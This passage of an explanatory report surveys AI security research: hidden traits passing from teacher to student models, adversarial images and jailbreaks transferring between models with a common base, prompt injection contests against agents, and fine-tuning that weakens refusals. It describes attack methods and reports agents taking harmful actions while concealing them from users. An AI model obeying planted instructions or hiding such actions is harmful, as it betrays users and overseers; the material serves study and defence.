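The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability students assign to the teacher's animal. The effect is statistically significant in every row, but it is usually tiny between different models. The last column overstates the effect in the lower rows because it excludes students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the students' language ability.

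The shared base mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, as they do in some kinds of distillation. A preference for bears then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This channel is less hidden, because the student still received the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from those probabilities eliminated most of the transfer.

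Ordinary prose can also carry a preference across model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers with a hidden preference for subjects such as New York City or Stalin, then removed every answer that a keyword filter or a language model flagged. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, about as readily as Gemma did, while clean control data did not have this effect. Sometimes the trained models came to favour Lenin instead of Stalin. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with number lists, in which teaching one trait often strengthens related ones. The prose experiment is not fully subliminal because the answers kept faint associations with their subject, which are probably why it worked between unrelated models.

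### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on a narrow choice of settings. LoRA is the most common kind of adapter. With 10,000 number lists, the trait transferred best in medium-sized adapters and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues later transferred a trait by fully fine-tuning Pythia, so "artifact" is too strong. Still, a developer with different settings might see no effect.

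The system prompt mattered even more. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A downstream developer who replaces the system prompt could switch off an inherited trait by accident, or test under one prompt and miss a trait that appears under another.

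A student model may also inherit something cruder than its teacher's preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had mostly learned the topic. With the colour crimson, however, students did learn the teacher's attitude. They named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

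In the same study, the trait also transferred to an image generator, Qwen-Image, which uses a language model to process its prompts. The researchers replaced that language model with a student trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured cats, and left the part that draws the pictures unchanged. The generator then drew cats more often, by 8.9 percentage points on one prompt. Colours and art styles did not transfer in this way.

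Traits can pass from a teacher model to a student without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and a judge model with a hidden trait only scored them. Some students acquired the judge's trait through the scores, but for many combinations of trait, text and student, transfer was not established. This matters because developers often use one model to grade another during post-training.

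A company that distils a model can reduce the risk from data such as numbers by using a teacher from another family, but this does not necessarily reduce the risk from ordinary prose. Inspecting the student's weights may help more than inspecting the data. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weights with those of its base and worked out which words the change favoured. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in its pictures. The method needs the weights of both models, and the researchers tested it on traits that can be named, such as animals, colours and objects. A tendency to give bad medical advice may not correspond to any one word.

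## Why models with a common base fail on the same inputs

Hidden traits passed most easily between models that started from the same weights. Models with a common base also tend to fail on the same inputs, even if nobody has poisoned anything. Researchers say that an input transfers when it makes one model fail and also makes another fail. Transfer lets an attacker look for weaknesses in a public base model and use them against products whose weights are private. It also means that if one company's screening software misjudges a job applicant with an unusual career, the applicant may do no better at the next company.

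### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Each layer of a model turns the input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers work from. If the early layers represent a harmful request much like a harmless one, the model is unlikely to refuse it. A fine-tuned model whose representations are nearly the same as its base model's should therefore fail on many of the same inputs.

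Researchers can't compare these lists number by number, because two models may hold the same information in different positions. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. If both models represent the same two questions alike and a third differently, the CKA score rises. The score runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones.

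Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, used this measure to tell copied models from independent ones. They put 200 questions to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and a range of other models. Similarity to Llama 2 averaged 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated models. One derived model, Llemma, was trained on a further 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as were used to pretrain Llama 2. Its similarity to Llama 2 in a middle layer was still 0.996, while a method that compares weights gave the same pair only 0.23.

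Two models with Llama's design, trained from scratch on other data, scored low on similarity, so the likeness does not come from the architecture. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only Llama 2's representations. It was right about 80% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2, but did no better than guessing on unrelated models.

Fine-tuning for a distant task can change a model's representations much more. In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025), image models fine-tuned on skin pictures had a similarity to their bases below 0.45, though the other datasets tested showed higher similarity. *Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025) also found that fine-tuning all of an image model's weights noticeably changed its representations unless the training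 deliberately preserved them.

In language models too, how much fine-tuning changes the base model depends on the task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that two tasks changed mainly the top layers of Google's BERT, while training it to analyse grammar changed the model from the fourth or fifth layer upwards. A company that turns a general chatbot into a customer-service chatbot probably keeps nearly all of the base model's representations and the weaknesses that come with them.

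### Images that mislead many systems at once

CLIP is a good test case because its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a representation, is public. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, a 2024 University of Oxford study, Hu, Gu and colleagues used only this encoder to alter photographs too slightly for people to notice. They then gave the photographs to more than 20 CLIP-based systems for outlining objects, detecting objects, writing captions or answering questions about pictures.

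Performance fell in all four tasks, and it fell most where a system depended most on CLIP, the shared component. One system for outlining objects dropped from 54.1 to 6.1 on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct outlines. Under the most effective attack, object detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance on kinds of object they had been trained to detect, and 14% on new kinds. Question-answering systems kept 67%. Detectors rely most on CLIP for kinds of object they were not trained to detect, while question-answering systems can often guess the answer from the wording of the question.

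The systems also often made the same mistake. Given one altered photograph, most of them reported a person who was not there. When Hu and colleagues altered the images using an encoder with CLIP's architecture but trained only to classify pictures, the images fooled the systems much less often. This suggests that much of the shared weakness comes from CLIP's pretraining.

Developers often leave an encoder like this unchanged and train only a small part on top of it. In those cases, the shared weakness resembles one faulty component used in many products more than a fault that survived fine-tuning. It is still inherited, but it is little evidence of what happens when developers retrain the encoder.

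*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared systems that share an encoder with systems that do not. The attack disrupts attention, which these models use to weigh different parts of a picture, and requires no knowledge of the final task. It cut CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 0%. For object-outlining systems built on DINOv2, another widely used image model, scores fell from 0.42 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

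The method barely worked against other encoders. In a test of matching pictures to captions, it succeeded on 99% of pictures with the encoder it was designed against, but on only 2% and 6% with two other image-and-text models. It also succeeded on only 6% with a version of CLIP with a different architecture, although the Oxford attack did transfer between CLIP encoders of different designs. The two attacks worked differently, and Silva and colleagues allowed changes only a quarter as large in their main caption tests, so a different encoder may protect against a weak attack but not a strong one.

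### Jailbreaks and similar language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether the similarity of two models predicts which jailbreaks work on both. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, for about two million answers in all, and another model scored how harmful and useful each answer was.

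To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to it in that model. The similarity score for two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their lists contain 150 different neighbours per prompt and the score is 50/150 ≈ 0.33. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour per prompt and score about 0.005. Scores above 0.5, which require agreement on about two-thirds of the neighbours, were rare.

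An input counted as a success if at least one of the ten answers passed the threshold for harm. Transfer was strong if the inputs that worked best on one model also succeeded on the other. The researchers measured this as the chance that an input that succeeded on the second model had scored higher on the first than an input that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 means that results on the first model don't help predict which inputs will succeed on the second.

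No highly similar pair of models showed weak jailbreak transfer, so similarity seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so models can share jailbreaks for other reasons. Some techniques may work on almost any model.

The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 separate results. They also report a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters and take it as a sign that the effect strengthens with scale. The evidence for this trend is thin because only six of the models were that large. Those six form 15 pairs, three of them between versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

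Similarity and jailbreak transfer could be correlated because similar models had similar safety training. To test this, the researchers trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This raised their similarity to that model, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks then transferred better to it, although the training had included none of its answers to harmful requests. The imitation may have changed more than the representations, but the experiment rules out shared refusal training as the whole explanation.

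*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks discovered on a base model transferred to its fine-tuned versions better than jailbreaks discovered on unrelated base models. Keeping the fine-tuning data and final weights secret therefore gives a company limited protection if its base model is public. Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, such as a separate classifier that checks its answers, because more safety training may leave the shared representations in place.

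Similarity predicts jailbreak transfer less well between model families than within them. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models from three families, again using CKA. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91, so ranking pairs by similarity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by transfer. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share somewhat fewer jailbreaks. Some of the trend in Angell's results may therefore reflect the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a similar divide for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Inputs developed on a small Qwen model succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model but less than 2% of the time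 on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Wertheizer and colleagues also trained an adapter that pushes a model's representations of harmful requests away from those of another model. Other parts of the training steer the model towards refusal and preserve its normal answers. For the open model Mistral, the success rate of 2,000 transferred jailbreaks fell from 36% to about 1%.

One of the paper's own checks weakens this evidence that similar representations cause transfer. Training without the push, but otherwise unchanged, also reduced transfer to zero. Without the push, the model also refused many more harmless requests, with its refusal rate on a difficult test rising by 32 percentage points instead of 4. The push helped keep the model usable, but the experiment does not show that it stopped the jailbreaks.

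### When every system fails the same person

Related systems can fail together even without an attacker. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture, the average quality of everyone's decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate in each single case than what it replaced. If two employers use the same ranking and it undervalues a good candidate, both miss that candidate, whereas a second, independent judgement might have caught the error. The result holds only under certain conditions, and in some of their cases monoculture does no harm.

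Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned from the employers to the applicants. They define outcome homogenization as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed independently)

Suppose three products each fail 5% of people. If the failures were independent, all three would fail the same 0.0125% of people (0.05³), or about 12 in a city of 100,000. If a shared fault makes all three fail the same 4% of people, that is 4,000 people, or 320 times the rate expected from independent failures (H = 4 / 0.0125 = 320). Each product's error rate is 5% in both cases, so testing the products one at a time would not reveal the difference.

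The ratio is easy to misread because its maximum depends on the number of products. If three products each fail 5% of people, at most 5% of people can be failed by all three, so the ratio cannot exceed 400. For two such products, the limit is 20. A ratio of 15 could therefore be close to the worst case for two products but far from it for three.

As in the pharmacy example, some of the overlap may come from hard cases. Suppose that 10% of people are hard cases, that each product fails half of them at random, and that no product ever fails anyone else. Each product then fails 5% of people, and all three fail 10% × 0.5³ = 1.25%. That is 100 times the 0.0125% expected if failures were independent, even though the products share no components. To measure the effect of shared components, researchers have to test the products on the same people and change only which components they share.

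Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using records about borrowers, census respondents and law students, they trained several small models to make different predictions about the same people. Either all the models learned from the same records, or each learned from its own records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model failed, although error rates were almost identical. The two approaches gave increasingly similar results as the datasets grew. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss most of it.

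Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, and a good common base can reduce joint failures. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected systems built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than those trained from scratch, but they did so less often. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the CLIP-based systems.

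In both images and text, systems that kept the base frozen and trained only a final layer had more homogeneous outcomes than fully fine-tuned ones. This fits the idea that joint failures come from what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. However, a method that changed only 0.08% of a language model's original weights gave about the same result as changing all of them, so the number of changed weights does not predict how alike the failures will be. The text experiments also used unrelated datasets with no people in common, and could compare outcomes only by gender.

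### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. Two accurate models agree on many right answers, so for the leaderboards the researchers counted only questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

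| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 40% for pairs of models with neither a base architecture nor a company in common. Sharing either was associated with a modest increase, of 7.6 percentage points for architecture and 6.6 for company. The study does not directly measure the effect of sharing a base model, because models can have the same architecture without coming from the same base model, as the two models built to Llama's design show.

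Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often. A company that switches to an unrelated but equally accurate model may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, or may not involve real errors. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and good models may converge on the most plausible one. If the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

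Shared errors can suggest that two models have a common base. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Shared errors also undermine tests in which one model marks another's answers. The judge passes a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A downstream developer who checks a product with a model related to its base model could miss the faults that the product inherited.

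In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model with one ranking, they would interview the same quarter and 75% would get none. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than sharing one model would, but far more than independent choices would. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job.

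The results differ when each firm can hire only one person. With 30 firms and 60 applicants, 30 people get jobs however the firms rank them, so the choice of models affects only who gets hired and where. When every firm used the same model, the successful applicants got several offers and took jobs at firms they liked better. But the firms were less likely to hire the applicants human reviewers had rated highest. Firms did best with the latest model from each of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models.

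### What a common base makes easier

In defense of shared systems, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that every firm could use one system that combines several algorithms. In the paper's simulations, this combined system found the best candidates most often. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

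These answers address Kleinberg and Raghavan's worry about the overall quality of decisions. They do less for the person who is rejected everywhere. A combined system makes fewer mistakes, but an applicant it wrongly rejects is still rejected at every firm that uses it, and a loss that is small on average can be large for the few people who bear it.

The leverage that the Stanford survey of foundation models described also applies to repairs. In the example of the three products, suppose the upstream developer fixes the fault that makes all three fail for the same 4% of people. Each product's failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, and if the remaining failures are independent, all three fail for only one person in a million. Three unrelated products with different faults would each need a separate investigation and repair, and the smallest company might never pay for its own. With a common base,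 one developer can do the work for all of them, provided the repair reaches the products already built on the old version.

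## Prompt injection in applications built on language models

Choosing an unrelated base model can reduce shared failures, but it does not avoid prompt injection, a weakness that comes from the way all language models take in text.

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. For instance, a program can send a database a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database stores it as a name instead of running it. A language model has only one channel, so the developer's system prompt, the user's request and any web page or email that the application fetches all reach it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples to give some parts more authority than others. Nothing in the architecture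 stops it from following an instruction in the wrong part, such as a fetched email.

A downstream developer therefore inherits the problem as soon as the product reads outside material, even without fine-tuning the model. Training a model to ignore every instruction in that material would not be a good solution, because many useful tasks require following such instructions, like installing a program according to its manual or answering an email that asks for a date.

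Suppose Maya asks an assistant to summarise her ten new emails. The application joins its own instructions, her request and the emails into one text and gives it to the model. One email is a newsletter, and its sender has added a footer telling any software that summarises it to mention pineapples. If the model treats the footer as an instruction rather than as content to summarise, Maya's summary will mention pineapples for no apparent reason. The sender needs only her email address to do this, not access to her account.

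The damage depends on what else the assistant can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an assistant that can also send mail, so a hidden line in an email could make it forward a month of internal messages to a stranger. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

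### Two public contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every scenario.

Participants could either type to the agent as its user or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a log file. The paper calls both methods prompt injection, though only the hidden kind fits the meaning used here. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For actions that the rules prohibited, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. (These are shares of user sessions, so they are not comparable with the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded.)

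The researchers then replayed successful attacks against other models. Models from the same family or developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to have the same weaknesses, as expected from the evidence on similar representations. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later contest that used only hidden instructions. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

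In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checked for urgent email. A successful attack made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the message out of its summary.

The headline rates therefore understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). Opus 4.5 passed the test in 24% of its harmful cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. These rates of harmful action matter more to a developer whose agent can take irreversible actions, since noticing the damage afterwards would not help.

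A developer can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different base model, but a model's general ability is not a reliable guide to its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than general ability.

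### Attacks that work on many models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all by the same participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers suspect that these attacks exploit something common in how developers train models to follow instructions.

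Attacks found on weak models transfer poorly to strong ones, which helps explain the earlier result that injections developed on a small Qwen model seldom worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks found on the strongest models, however, work on almost all models, so a company whose product uses a weaker model is exposed to attacks that people developed against another company's stronger one.

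The contest gave attackers some advantages they would not normally have. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text went in, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their filters. Effort was uneven, because people chose their own targets and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may make attacks seem to transfer between models more easily than they do. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the ranking.

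Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, which is doubtful for skilled attackers. The rates average all participants' attempts, including those of beginners and the rough drafts of experts, so the best participants may have done much better.

### What a rate of 0.5% means

If each attempt against the most robust model in the contest has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

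Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks on Opus 4.5.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Treating attempts as independent works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, as with the backdoored agents. In the contest, about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced no successes in 24 of the 37 scenarios. The 63% calculated for 200 attempts could therefore be far too high for one product and too low for another.

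Attackers with access to the same model can also test their attacks in private and send only a version that worked. The 0.5% success rate counts failed drafts, so it can understate the risk from these attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. An attacker who could copy the victim's set-up exactly would therefore have a success rate closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Few attackers can do that, because they can't see the rest of the conversation, but anyone can buy access to a widely used base model, which is the most important part of the set-up.

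### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the contest throughout 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter, April, June, July and August. Gray Swan built a benchmark from the rounds in the first half of the year, using 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. According to Anthropic, 0.1% of these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on the first try and 1.0% within 15 tries. The 15-try figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

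Anthropic was reporting on its own products, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks would have been tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faced attacks designed for other models.

Hidden instructions still work better than direct attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

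Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses, because a fixed list of attacks doesn't show how a model responds to an attacker that learns. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and Gray Swan later trained a stronger version. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. "Probes" are filters that inspect outside material before the model acts on it.

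| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 went from the second-best result to the worst without any change to the model. A low success rate therefore depends partly on the attacker. Anthropic points out that Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, an advantage real attackers lack. Even so, with the probes on, the stronger version succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

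The results for Fable 5.1 also show a problem with another of Anthropic's safeguards. When a filter flags a request that may involve hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were against it rather than Fable 5.1, which answered 2,826 requests.

The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the filter decided which model got which request and Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. Still, a customer who builds on Fable 5.1 also inherits weaknesses from Opus 4.8.

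### Training, written rules and filters

Upstream developers can train a model on examples of prompt injection to teach it to ignore them. They do this once, and every product built on the model benefits. The software developer Willison (2026) thinks such training does make attacks much harder, but warns that 6,000 failed attempts on one assistant don't guarantee that it is secure. That many failures would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 2,000 attacks succeed only if the attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks. Attackers don't choose at random, and a single new idea can work repeatedly.

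Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attack examples left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

Downstream developers can add a rule against prompt injection to the system prompt. Reflection AI tested 11 open-weight models with a short rule telling the agent to treat outside material as data and to take instructions only from the user. On one of its two tests, the rule cut attackers' success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling, from 32.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Reflection's own Beam. The rule had little effect on performance when no attack was present. The share of tasks that the models completed changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points, and one task was worth about a point.

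But the rule is itself text in the same stream, so the model may fail to follow it. Reflection AI used one attack, worded the same way for every model, and says that the results do not cover attackers who adapt. When Shade attacked Beam in other software, few attempts succeeded, but a persistent search could still find an attack that worked in most scenarios. The study's low score for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is also misleading, since the model resisted most attacks partly because it completed few tasks of any kind.

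Filters work outside the model, so a developer can update them without retraining it. They take extra computing and sometimes block harmless material. Anthropic combines its probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. In a test of agents that use a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these safeguards, and none did with them.

Those attacks were developed against the older Opus 4.7, so the zero does not show that the filters would stop someone who targets them. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have easily beaten defences initially reported to have a 0% attack success rate. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both filters independently, but filters can share weaknesses just as models do.

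### Limits on what an agent can do

Training, rules and filters make a successful injection less likely. A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs, which limit an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from deciding which steps it takes.

The simplest version for Maya's assistant is to have the surrounding program block it from sending or deleting anything as long as the emails are in the model's input. The model may still produce a request to forward her messages, but no software carries it out. This protection works however cleverly the email is written, provided the program is correct and the developer has closed every route by which data could leave. However, Maya can no longer ask the assistant to read and answer her mail with a single request.

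A more flexible design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything. Suppose Maya wants the assistant to send Tom the meeting date from Anna's latest email. One model receives only her request and writes the steps: find the email, extract a date, send it to Tom. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is a date and sends it.

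Anna's email cannot change the recipient or add a step, whatever it contains, but it can still supply the wrong date. The design requires extra calls to a model and cannot handle a request such as "do whatever Anna asks", where the steps depend on the email.

The developer can also require Maya to approve risky actions. This keeps the assistant useful, but the protection depends on how carefully she reviews them. An agent's record of its actions can be too long for anyone to check properly, and in the contest the harmful actions were of the same general kind as those in the agent's real task.

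None of these limits guarantees an accurate summary. An assistant with no tools could still leave out the contract deadline, because summarising involves deciding what to leave out. But building these limits also gives a developer the action checks recommended earlier against backdoors.

### Can anyone solve it completely?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest published in March 2026. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes these attacks as an "ongoing challenge" and emphasises that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The agency hopes for tools and practices that "can make progress against these hard problems", but does not say whether a complete solution is possible.

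*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, speaking at a conference in June, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. Fogel is a researcher with OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security.

Neither statement shows that a solution is impossible, and a future architecture might separate instructions from data. For products built on today's models, Willison advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

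## What fine-tuning does to robustness and safety training

A developer can train a base model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions, but products built on the model benefit only if this training survives fine-tuning. Backdoors often survive fine-tuning. Safety training is less durable, and even harmless data can weaken it.

If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on 2,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers and no refusals, each example makes the model a little more likely to answer whatever a user asks.

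According to research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), the safety training that teaches a model to refuse mainly affects the first few tokens of its answers and a small fraction of its weights. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and further training can quickly move the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

### Harmless data and fewer refusals

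Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating.

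| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI fine-tuned on its own servers. Stanford HAI (2024) concluded in a policy brief on the study that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

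Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended strongly on the style of the data. For the seven models in the main experiment, general instructions and coding requests weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. Maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42, and all 3 involved the same model trained on maths. For example, Llama 3.1 refused to explain how to rob a bank, both before and after training on 1,600 maths problems. When trained instead on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began listing the steps.

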